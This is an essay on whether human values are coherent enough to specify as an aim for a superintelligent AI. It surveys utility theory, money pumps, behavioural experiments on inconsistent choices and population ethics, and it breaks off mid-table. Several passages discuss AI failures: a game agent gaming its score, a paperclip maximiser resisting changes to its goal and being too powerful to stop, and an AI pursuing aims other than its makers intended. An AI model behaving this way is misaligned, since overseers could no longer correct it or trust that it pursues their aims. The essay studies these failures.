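# Whether human values are coherent enough to specify for a superintelligent optimiser

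## What it means to specify human values

The value-specification problem is how to describe what people value well enough that a very powerful AI acting on the description would bring about results those people accept. A specification is any description of what an AI should aim at, whether a handwritten rule, a pattern learned from data, or a procedure for working out what the aim should be. The problem is most serious for a superintelligence, which Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines as a mind far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, including general wisdom and social skills.

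In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that is trained to make humans smile and might learn an aim it can satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The AI need not be malicious or stupid to do this. Ordinarily, most smiles come from people who are pleased about something, so counting smiles is a fair way to tell whether people are cheerful. But a machine that can rearrange a solar system can produce smiles without people. The smile count is a proxy, a stand-in that an optimiser pursues in place of what people really value. The solar system full of faces is an edge case, an unusual outcome that scores very well by the specification but badly by the values behind it.

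### Where the worry comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the same worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). In the story of the Monkey's Paw, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. A bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight from war games whose scoring rules do not match what the country wants may win under those rules even as the country is destroyed.

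Wiener's conclusion applies to a machine that acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in before it finishes. The users of such a machine had better be sure that they gave it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation". If a machine is slow or people can stop it, they can describe their purpose less accurately. Bostrom's superintelligence leaves very little room for such errors. Its designers choose its original motivations, which need not resemble human ones. Its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. It might also be too powerful to stop, so its designers might be unable to correct their first description.

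The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the point in general terms in 2014, in a passage quoted in Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015). When an objective depends on only some of the variables that describe the world, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Soares applied this to a real proposal that closely resembles Yudkowsky's example. In 2001, Bill Hibbard had suggested training a simple system to recognise positive emotions from faces, voices and body language, and then building an intelligent system to produce as many of them as possible. Soares pictured each possible outcome as a point with three coordinates: how many human-shaped objects look happy, how big they are on average, and how much they matter morally. Nearly all human experience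 falls in one small region, where the objects are people about two metres tall. Hibbard's goal depends only on the count, which is highest outside that region, where the objects are tiny animatronic figures with no moral worth. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

Extreme optimisation is a search of this kind over so many possible outcomes that the one it selects lies far outside ordinary experience. Goodhart's law describes a milder form of the problem, in which a measure stops tracking what it measures once people make it a target.

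### Utility functions

Russell's formulation assumes that an aim can be written as a mathematical function. This is usually a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In practice, asking whether human values are coherent often means asking whether a utility function could represent them.

For a plain ranking the numbers carry little information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 2, Cardiff 3 records that order, and so does 1, 2, 900. Once chance comes in, the spacing matters, because the traveller may have to choose between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam. The trick for finding the spacing is to vary the odds of the lottery until the traveller no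 longer cares which of the two to take. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok then gets

$$u(\text{Bangkok}) = \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 = 0.75.$$

The right-hand side is the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. The end points are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4, still three quarters of the way up.

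This works only if the traveller's preferences hang together. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out what "hanging together" has to involve. Their theorem needs four conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries (a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize):

- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: a person who finds Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, finds Cardiff at least as good as Amsterdam.
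- Independence: adding the same chance of some third thing to both options does not change which one the person prefers. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.
- Continuity: when three options run from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one.

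Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. In the proof, completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in a single order. Continuity ensures that, for every outcome between the best and the worst, there is a gamble between those two that the person finds exactly as good. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then allows every prize in a complicated lottery to be replaced with its matching gamble. This reduces the lottery to one overall chance of getting the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected utility.

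Preferences that meet the conditions are called coherent. Coherent preferences need not be good ones, since a paperclip maximiser can have them as well as a saint. Nor does the theorem imply that anyone has a number in mind when choosing. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend and options such as a $1 million liver transplant that saves one child, a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three people, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected hundred. If we set aside options too large for the budget, an administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible will choose as if every life had the same price, even if they find the idea of such a price repugnant. If no single price fits the choices, moving the same money around would save more people.

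Two of the conditions look doubtful when the options are morally serious. One is continuity, which implies that no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse even the tiniest chance of it for a small gain. Many people say that no odds would make them risk their life for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. That reply works for people who misjudge their own attitude to risk, but not for someone who refuses on principle to accept any chance of a particular wrong, whatever the gain.

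Whether a person's preferences are complete depends on what a preference is. If a preference is a disposition to choose, preferences are always complete, because a person who has to choose will choose something. If it is a judgement that one thing is better than another, a person may have no judgement about some pairs, such as whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Preferences are incomplete when they leave some pairs neither ranked nor equally good, and many philosophers see nothing irrational in this.

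### The money pump

The best-known argument for having coherent preferences is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay 1 cent to trade a slice for one they like better. They start with a slice of mushroom.

| Swap | Eater now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 1 cent |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | 2 cents |
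| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 3 cents |

The eater is back at the start and 3 cents poorer, and the vendor can repeat the trades. The toppings come from Yudkowsky's essay, where only one of the swaps costs anything, but the argument is older. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, told it about a Mr. S., who must choose between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salary gap is small, but prefers the assistant's $6,000 to the full professor's $5,000. His preferences form a circle, and the department head collects a bribe for each move around it.

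Davidson and colleagues objected to more than the bribes Mr. S. pays. Their more basic complaint was that whichever job he takes, he prefers another one. This is a worse problem for an AI's aim than the lost money, because an optimiser working from a cyclic ranking has no best outcome to look for.

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) grants that an eater who knows the whole sequence of offers can avoid the standard pump. The eater can reason backwards that accepting onion will lead to buying back the mushroom slice, so it is better to stop at pineapple, having paid one cent for a slice they prefer to the first one. Gustafsson repairs the pump by putting the payment first. The vendor begins by offering to let the eater keep the mushroom slice for good if they pay a cent. If the eater refuses, the vendor will offer onion for nothing, and if the eater refuses that too, pineapple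 for nothing. At the last offer, the eater would take pineapple over mushroom. The second offer is therefore a choice between onion and pineapple, and the eater would take onion. That makes the first offer a choice between onion and mushroom minus a cent, so the eater pays to keep a slice they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

Gustafsson argues that there are compelling money pumps of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Others are less convinced, especially about completeness. People have also used this idea to argue that sufficiently advanced AIs will act as expected-utility maximisers, because any other agent is open to sure losses and such AIs will avoid those losses. The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that argument.

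Even if every money-pump argument succeeds, these arguments give limited help to someone writing a specification. A person with cyclic preferences among three pizza toppings has a reason to break the cycle, but no reason to break it in one place rather than another. The toppings have six strict orderings, and a vendor could not exploit any of them. This hardly matters for pizza, but if the cycle ran through freedom, safety and comfort, each way of breaking it would give the AI a different aim, and consistency alone would not determine which aim was faithful to the person.

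### What "human values" might refer to

Preferences may also be the wrong thing to describe. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguished several things an AI could align with, and these differ even for a request as simple as "make people smile".

An AI that follows instructions does literally what the person says, so it might meet the request with tiny smiley faces. Gabriel's examples of this literalism are King Midas and a game-playing agent trained to maximise its score in a boat race, which circled collecting points and never finished. An AI that follows the person's intentions would understand that the request was about cheering people up. That is a large improvement, and it already requires much knowledge of language and culture. But people can intend foolish or cruel things, and a fast machine will encounter situations nobody has formed an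 intention about.

The AI might instead go by preferences, which Gabriel divides into revealed and informed. Revealed preferences are those that show in a person's behaviour, so a machine can observe them. But they include the preferences of addicts, the wish to see other people fail, and the modest hopes of people who have adapted to deprivation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which reuses Gabriel's list, notes that existing systems rely heavily on this kind of evidence, although someone can click on a link without gaining anything from it. Informed preferences are what a person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal of this kind, in which a superintelligence acts on what people would agree in wanting after such a correction. Gabriel objects, following David Hume, that a well-informed and perfectly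 logical person can still want to do harm.

A person's interests are the things that are good for them, such as health, security, education and relationships, whether or not they want them. Gabriel thinks that people disagree less about these than about what is rational. But stealing may be in someone's interest, and a list of interests does not determine how to trade one person's off against another's, or whether animals and future people count. Gabriel settles on values, meaning that an AI should do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. In practice, this means aligning the AI with people's beliefs about what is good, and somebody still has to decide which beliefs to use, and whose.

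Later writers disagree about the items on this list. Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi, in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), place Russell among those who would align AI with human preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects preferences as the final target. It argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values but poor substitutes for them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to work with. It proposes a narrower definition, under which values are the criteria a person uses in choosing that are not merely a means to something else, and interviewers can at least ask people about those criteria.

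The choice of target changes what it would take for human values to be coherent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions apply to preferences. A person might violate them every day and still have a fairly definite well-being, or satisfy them and hold contradictory moral beliefs. The mathematical form of the system also favours some moral theories over others. Gabriel doubts that engineers can build the system first and add any morality they like afterwards, because a system that maximises a total reward fits utilitarian theories more easily than it fits rights, which rule out doing certain things to a person however large the total.

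### Four questions, and a different one

People arguing about how to specify human values often conflate several questions. One is whether the intended target, whichever of Gabriel's candidates it is, is coherent. Money pumps and the four conditions are relevant to this question and little else.

Another question is whether anyone, human or machine, could identify the target. A person might have perfectly consistent preferences that can't be inferred from their behaviour because, as Gabriel notes, any observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions. Conversely, a complete record of someone's contradictory wishes would identify those wishes perfectly but still leave the AI without a consistent aim.

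Soares considers a superintelligent system told to find a process that removes cancer cells from a body without harming the patient. This instruction does not rule out stealing resources, wrecking the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping test subjects. How many such gaps are tolerable in a description of human values depends on whether value is fragile, meaning that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values would produce a future worth little by the right ones. Soares adopts this assumption from Yudkowsky without arguing for it, and most of the case against writing values down by hand depends on it.

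Finally, how exactly human values must be specified depends heavily on how hard the AI optimises its target and on whether people can interrupt it. Wiener's bottle factory is dangerous because it makes as many bottles as it can. If the owner had set a quota, the same crude description of success would have done little damage. Soares mentions systems that optimise less hard as a promising line of research but sets them aside.

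Whether human values are coherent and whether powerful AI will be disastrous are separate questions. Someone who thinks human values are a muddle can consistently be relaxed about powerful AI if they also think nobody needs to build an extreme optimiser. A person can also expect disaster while believing that human values are perfectly coherent, because the description of those values will be slightly wrong and the system will optimise for it as hard as it can.

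Getting a trained AI to adopt the target is a different problem from specifying it. An AI clever enough to work out what its makers intended will not necessarily pursue it. Soares compares such an AI to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and keep using contraceptives. Yudkowsky distinguished this problem from choosing a good aim and considered it harder. The 2004 paper uses the smiley faces to illustrate the harder problem, but the example fits both. The makers may have asked for smiles when they should have asked for something else, which would be an error in the specification. Or they may have had a good aim in mind but trained an AI with a different one, in which case a better description of human values would not have prevented the failure.

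## How consistent people's choices are, before and after reflection

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that even an extremely powerful machine that aimed to satisfy people's preferences could not create a world that suits incoherent ones, and that it would do better to rewrite them. As evidence that people's preferences are incoherent, they cited a 1953 paper by the economist Maurice Allais and a 1981 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Allais's paper concerns how people treat risk, while Tversky and Kahneman's concerns how people respond to wording, a more worrying failure for anyone who wants to know which outcomes a person prefers.

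### The Allais choices

In the usual dollar version of Allais's problem, a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The person then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Allais expected people to take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* lists experiments from 1974 onwards that found this pattern.

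Either answer seems sensible on its own. To see why they clash, suppose that a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles every gamble.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| First choice, risky | nothing | $5m | $1m |
| Second choice, safer | $1m | $1m | nothing |
| Second choice, riskier | nothing | $5m | nothing |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes. The two choices offer identical options on the other eleven tickets. Independence requires the person to ignore whatever two options share, so they must play safe both times or take the risk both times.

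No utility function fits the common pattern, however much or little the person cares about money. Preferring the certain million means that

$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(1)$ from both sides leaves $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$. Preferring the riskier option in the second choice means that

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0),$$

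and subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ gives exactly the opposite inequality.

Allais put problems like this to the statistician Leonard Savage in Paris in 1952, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. On reflection Savage switched one of them, and wrote in 1954 that "I have corrected an error". Allais thought there was no error to correct. Mongin (2019) reconstructs Allais's case as an argument about what it is reasonable to prefer. It contrasts this with how decision theorists have used the paradox since the late 1970s, as experimental evidence that people do not maximise expected utility.

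The Allais paradox is less robust in experiments than its fame suggests. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called it fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters present each gamble as a plain list of probabilities. It can reverse with other designs.

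Allais also described a related effect. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) looked at 143 versions of this test from 39 articles and again found that the result depends on how the test is designed.

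"Fragile" means that the lopsided pattern comes and goes. People who don't follow Allais's pattern may still be violating independence in the other direction. Violations also occur when the stakes aren't imaginary millions. In *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025), humans and monkeys chose between gambles with matching payoffs, and both species violated independence over a broad range of probabilities.

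Still, this supports Muehlhauser and Helm less than it seems to. Someone with Allais's preferences can rank all certain outcomes in a single order, and if they do, there is a best world for a machine to aim at. But the machine lacks a utility function that determines how much risk to take on that person's behalf to get there.

### When the answer depends on how someone asks

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a way to make people rank the same two bets in opposite orders. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

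In the first experiment of Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, 173 male students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in several pairs. About an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the six pairs analysed, 127 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Hardly anyone put a higher price on the safer bet every time they had chosen the long shot.

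Perhaps the students were just careless. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a model in which people have one true preference between the bets and sometimes slip, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let $p$ be the probability that someone truly prefers the safer bet. Let $a$ be the proportion of cases in which both answers favoured the safer bet, and $d$ the proportion in which both favoured the long shot. Let $b$ be the proportion in which the student chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, and $c$ the proportion with the opposite mismatch. Whatever the two rates of slips, the model implies that

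$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}.$$

The observed proportions were $a = 0.085$, $b = 0.425$, $c = 0.031$ and $d = 0.459$, which make the right-hand side about 0.29. No value of $p$ fits, because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25. The model comes closest at $p = 1/2$, where the two kinds of mismatch, $b$ and $c$, would be equally common. In the data, $b$ was nearly fourteen times as common as $c$.

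Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the effect on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, both for bets that gain money on average and for bets that lose it (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). For one typical pair of casino bets, 87% of the people who chose the safer bet set a higher price on the long shot (Slovic, *The Construction of Preference*).

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments in 1979 that they had designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen objections, including weak incentives and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, and built their study to address them. The reversals persisted, as they did when other researchers raised the stakes or put the cash on a desk in front of the participants. According to Slovic, the reversals disappeared only in market settings with repetition,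 feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently learn to make their prices and choices consistent, but few choices about careers or medical treatment come with that kind of training.

In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested whether reversals come from circular preferences or from the way people price bets, by also having people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Only 10% of the reversals involved a cycle among choices. In the other 90%, the price people named for a bet was inconsistent with their choice between that bet and cash, and by far the most common error was pricing the long shot too high. Slovic's explanation is that when people have to answer in dollars, they focus more on the prize, which is also in dollars. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week of free films instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

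Many people therefore have one fairly orderly ranking when they choose and another when they name prices. A specification based on their choices would rank options differently from one based on their prices, and we can't tell from the data which ranking, if either, is the real one.

Rewording the same options can change which one people choose. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, people read about a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose to save the 200. A second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 22% chose the 400 deaths. Both groups chose between the same two programmes. If the groups were otherwise alike, the wording determined the answer for at least half of the people.

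### Cycles, or changes of mind

Cyclic preferences like the pizza eater's would do the most damage to a specification. The classic evidence for them is Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24. Tversky showed the chances as slices of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. People who take the bigger prize when the chances look equal, and the better chance when the difference is obvious, will prefer each gamble to the next but the last to the first. From 18 students, Tversky picked eight who had shown signs of this pattern and offered them each pair 20 times. If the option a student chose more often in each pair counts as the one they preferred, most of the eight had cyclic preferences.

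That last step is the problem. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, pointed out that a person who changes their mind can produce such a circle without ever having a cyclic preference. Suppose someone ranks three gambles A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B a third of the time. They will choose A over B on two-thirds of occasions, B over C on two-thirds, and C over A on two-thirds. A fair test has to allow for this. Since a transitive ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", any mixture of transitive rankings satisfies

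$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2,$$

where each term is how often the person makes that choice. A person with a fixed cycle would score 3. Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests of this kind to older data and to a new experiment with 18 people, and found few violations beyond what chance would produce.

This removes most of the evidence for stable cycles. It is weaker evidence that people have a stable ranking, because someone who picked a new ranking at random before each choice would also pass the test.

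### Where choices do hang together

Much of the work above used problems that researchers had designed to trip people up. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used more ordinary ones. In the study, 1,182 Dutch adults each divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, at different prices, knowing that one of the two, picked with equal odds, would pay out. If someone chooses one split when a second is cheaper, and later chooses the second when the first is cheaper, no utility function in which more money is better can fit both choices. The study scored each person by how much their budgets would have to shrink to remove all such contradictions. The average score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect consistency, which corresponds to shrinking the budgets by about 12%.

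A score one standard deviation higher was also associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth, which suggests that at least some of the inconsistency reflects poor decision-making. But the participants answered similar questions in a single format, so someone could score 1 on this test and still choose one bet over another while putting a higher price on the bet they rejected.

Guzmán and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of test to moral judgements. Their wartime dilemma let people choose a compromise, sacrificing some civilians to save some soldiers, and the researchers varied how many civilians would die for each soldier saved. People did choose compromises, and their judgements generally met the consistency conditions as that number changed. This is good evidence that people can make consistent trade-offs between lives within one scenario. It doesn't show whether the same person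 would make compatible trade-offs in a different scenario, or in the same one with different wording.

### What people do when they see the conflict

If an inconsistency is a mistake, people should want to fix it once they notice it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this in 1971 with 14 students who played the bets for real money. They interviewed the 11 who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how someone could use a money pump to exploit them, and two refused to change their answers.

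A transcript of one interview shows that a person can see that one of his answers has to change and still stand by both. The student had chosen the safer bet over a long shot all three times, but priced the safer bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein took him through a cycle of trades that left him 149 points down. He laughed, agreed that the pattern "ain't so good", and said he might change something. But he said that lowering the long shot's price to 399 would be wrong, because it was worth more than that to him, and that he would still be happier playing the safer bet.

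Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave 29 people a written argument against their Allais choices and then asked them to choose again. Violating independence was still the most common response. The sample was tiny and no money was at stake, but a recent rerun that paid 147 people according to their choices got much the same result. Before reading the arguments, 41% of them violated independence, about equally in the two directions. Of the 60 violators, 32 switched to complying after reading the case for independence. Of the 87 who had complied, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading the case for it. Overall compliance hardly changed, but violations now ran 50 to 11 in Allais's direction, so reflection seems to have turned what looked like noise into a systematic preference.

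Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They first showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six consistency rules as simple diagrams. Participants could accept each rule, letting it make a choice for them, or make the choice themselves. About 85% accepted the typical rule, while about 10% accepted deliberately silly rules that prescribed the opposite. Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, the researchers showed participants each clash between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and let them change the choices, drop the rule or leave both unchanged.

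| Rule | Clashes | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left the clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair, same choice | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Swapping a prize that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

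In the remaining cases people changed something but stayed inconsistent. Across all six rules, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of clashes and gave up the rule in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret this as a sign that many violations are mistakes.

In their follow-up with 500 people online, which focused on independence, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of clashes. But they changed them just as often when their choices clashed with the silly opposite of independence, so at least some of the people who "corrected" themselves were probably just deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. People with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either.

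In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule. People corrected themselves reliably more often for the real rule than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the rule about removing an unchosen option. When they tested the second rule on 451 new participants, they found the same effect, but it was much smaller. People who had accepted and broken the rule fixed 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for its opposite.

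Bayle and colleagues suggest in one place that people who violate independence are rejecting it, and in another that independence may be too complicated for people to see their mistake. Their data don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the results are more encouraging for a ranking of outcomes than for a full utility function, because a ranking needs transitivity, which is one of the rules people seem willing to correct their choices to follow.

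A newer experiment, reported in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), is less encouraging even about that. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues thought the silly rules in the earlier experiment had made the sensible ones look better than they were. They left out the silly rules, let people revise all their choices, whether or not those choices conflicted, and used lotteries that give people some reason to break a rule. In the example below, the top row shows the probability of each column.

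| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%, so the first has better odds. But someone who takes the first has a 20% chance of winning nothing and seeing that the second would have paid €30. A person who hates that regret might sensibly take the second.

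Under these conditions, average acceptance of the rules fell to 61%. Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Intentional violations also significantly outnumbered mistakes for transitivity. I would not put too much weight on the exact split, because a violation counted as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and ended up not endorsing it. Someone who had never understood the rule could easily do both.

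Reflection did help in a more realistic setting. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (*Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their choices conflicted, and let them reconsider. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with almost all of the conditions the researchers tested.

In all of these experiments, the researchers point out the conflict to the participants. Without that help, reflection may do little to make choices more consistent, even among experts. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem and some trolley problems, in which one person's death would save several others. The wording and order of the cases swayed the philosophers as much as they swayed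 other academics. Making them pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not shrink the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

### Noise, or preferences made on the spot

On one view of these results, people have stable preferences but report them badly. Inattention, fatigue and hard arithmetic cause the errors, and better questions or more data would reveal the underlying preferences. The market experiments that eliminated preference reversals fit this view, as do the corrected violations of transitivity and the link between consistency and wealth.

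Slovic argues instead that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. On this view, asking people to price options can produce a different ranking from asking them to choose between them, because they had no ranking beforehand. This explains why the reversals mostly run in one direction, which random errors in reporting a single preference cannot explain.

People can construct preferences in an orderly way, so consistent answers do not settle the dispute. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would pay that many dollars for various products, and then bid for them. Students with above-median numbers bid 57 to 107% more than the rest, yet nearly all the students bid more for the better of two wines. Their bids were sensible relative to one another, even though an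 irrelevant number had influenced the overall level. Guzmán and colleagues similarly propose that judgements about their moral dilemmas are coherent because the mind builds a temporary ranking of the possible solutions for each situation.

Each view is probably right about some preferences. Almost everyone prefers $5 to $4 before being asked, but few people have a settled price for a 31% chance of 1,600 points. Where the noise view is right, an AI could ask a person the same question many times and average the answers. Averaging also gives a more precise answer where the construction view is right, but only to that particular question, and asking another way would give a different precise answer. The student in Lichtenstein's interview bid 500, 650 and 550 points for the long shot on three occasions. Those bids average about 567, still far above the 400 he bid every time for the bet he preferred.

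## Moral conflicts that careful reasoning does not remove

The student whom Lichtenstein interviewed contradicted himself about two bets, and better questions might have shown which of his answers to trust. Some moral contradictions persist even when people understand the options perfectly and can think for as long as they like, so they don't look like mistakes of that kind. Philosophers have worked on them for forty years and still disagree. Many concern how many people should exist and how well off they should be. Hardly anyone has to settle that question in ordinary life, but a superintelligence shaping the long-run future might.

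### Adding people and levelling

The best-known case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It starts with a world of 1 billion people who all have excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100, where zero is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it.

Adding 1 billion people at welfare 40 to the 1 billion at 100 doesn't seem to make the world worse, because the new lives are worth living and nobody else loses anything. Levelling everyone at 75 then looks like an improvement. Half the people lose 25 and the other half gain 35, so average welfare rises from 70 to 75 and the inequality disappears. If every pair of worlds can be ranked, 2 billion people at 75 must be better than 1 billion at 100.

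The same two moves work again. Each round doubles the population by adding people at 40% of the existing welfare level, then brings everyone to 75% of that level. After $n$ rounds there are $2^n$ billion people, each with a welfare of $100 \times 0.75^n$.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 100 |
| 1 | 2 billion | 75 |
| 4 | 16 billion | 32 |
| 8 | 256 billion | 10 |
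| 16 | 65.5 trillion | 1 |

Anyone who accepts every move must also accept that 65.5 trillion lives barely worth living are better than a billion excellent ones, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarians, who rank worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, accept it outright because the larger population's total welfare is more than 600 times as great.

Ranking worlds by average welfare blocks the argument at the first addition, which lowers the average from 100 to 70. But if a billion people are in agony at −100, adding another billion at −90 raises the average to −95, so anyone who ranks by averages has to call the addition an improvement.

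### Arrhenius's theorem

Perhaps Parfit's argument just contains one bad premise. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has tested this by looking for ever weaker premises that still produce a contradiction. Some people can live with the Repugnant Conclusion, so Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, started from something harder to accept. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any world of excellent lives and any number of people suffering terribly, a world containing those sufferers and enough barely good lives is better than the excellent world. Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations meets all five of these conditions:

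| Condition | What it requires | What giving it up allows |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | Of two equally large populations, one is better if its members are all equally well off and all better off than anyone in the other. | A world may be no better than one in which the same number of people are all worse off. |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones makes up for a slight loss to one other person. | One person's slight loss may outweigh that gain for any number of others. |
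| Non-Elitism | One person may lose slightly if this lifts enough worse-off people to that person's new level. | Sparing one person a slight loss may outweigh lifting any number of others. |
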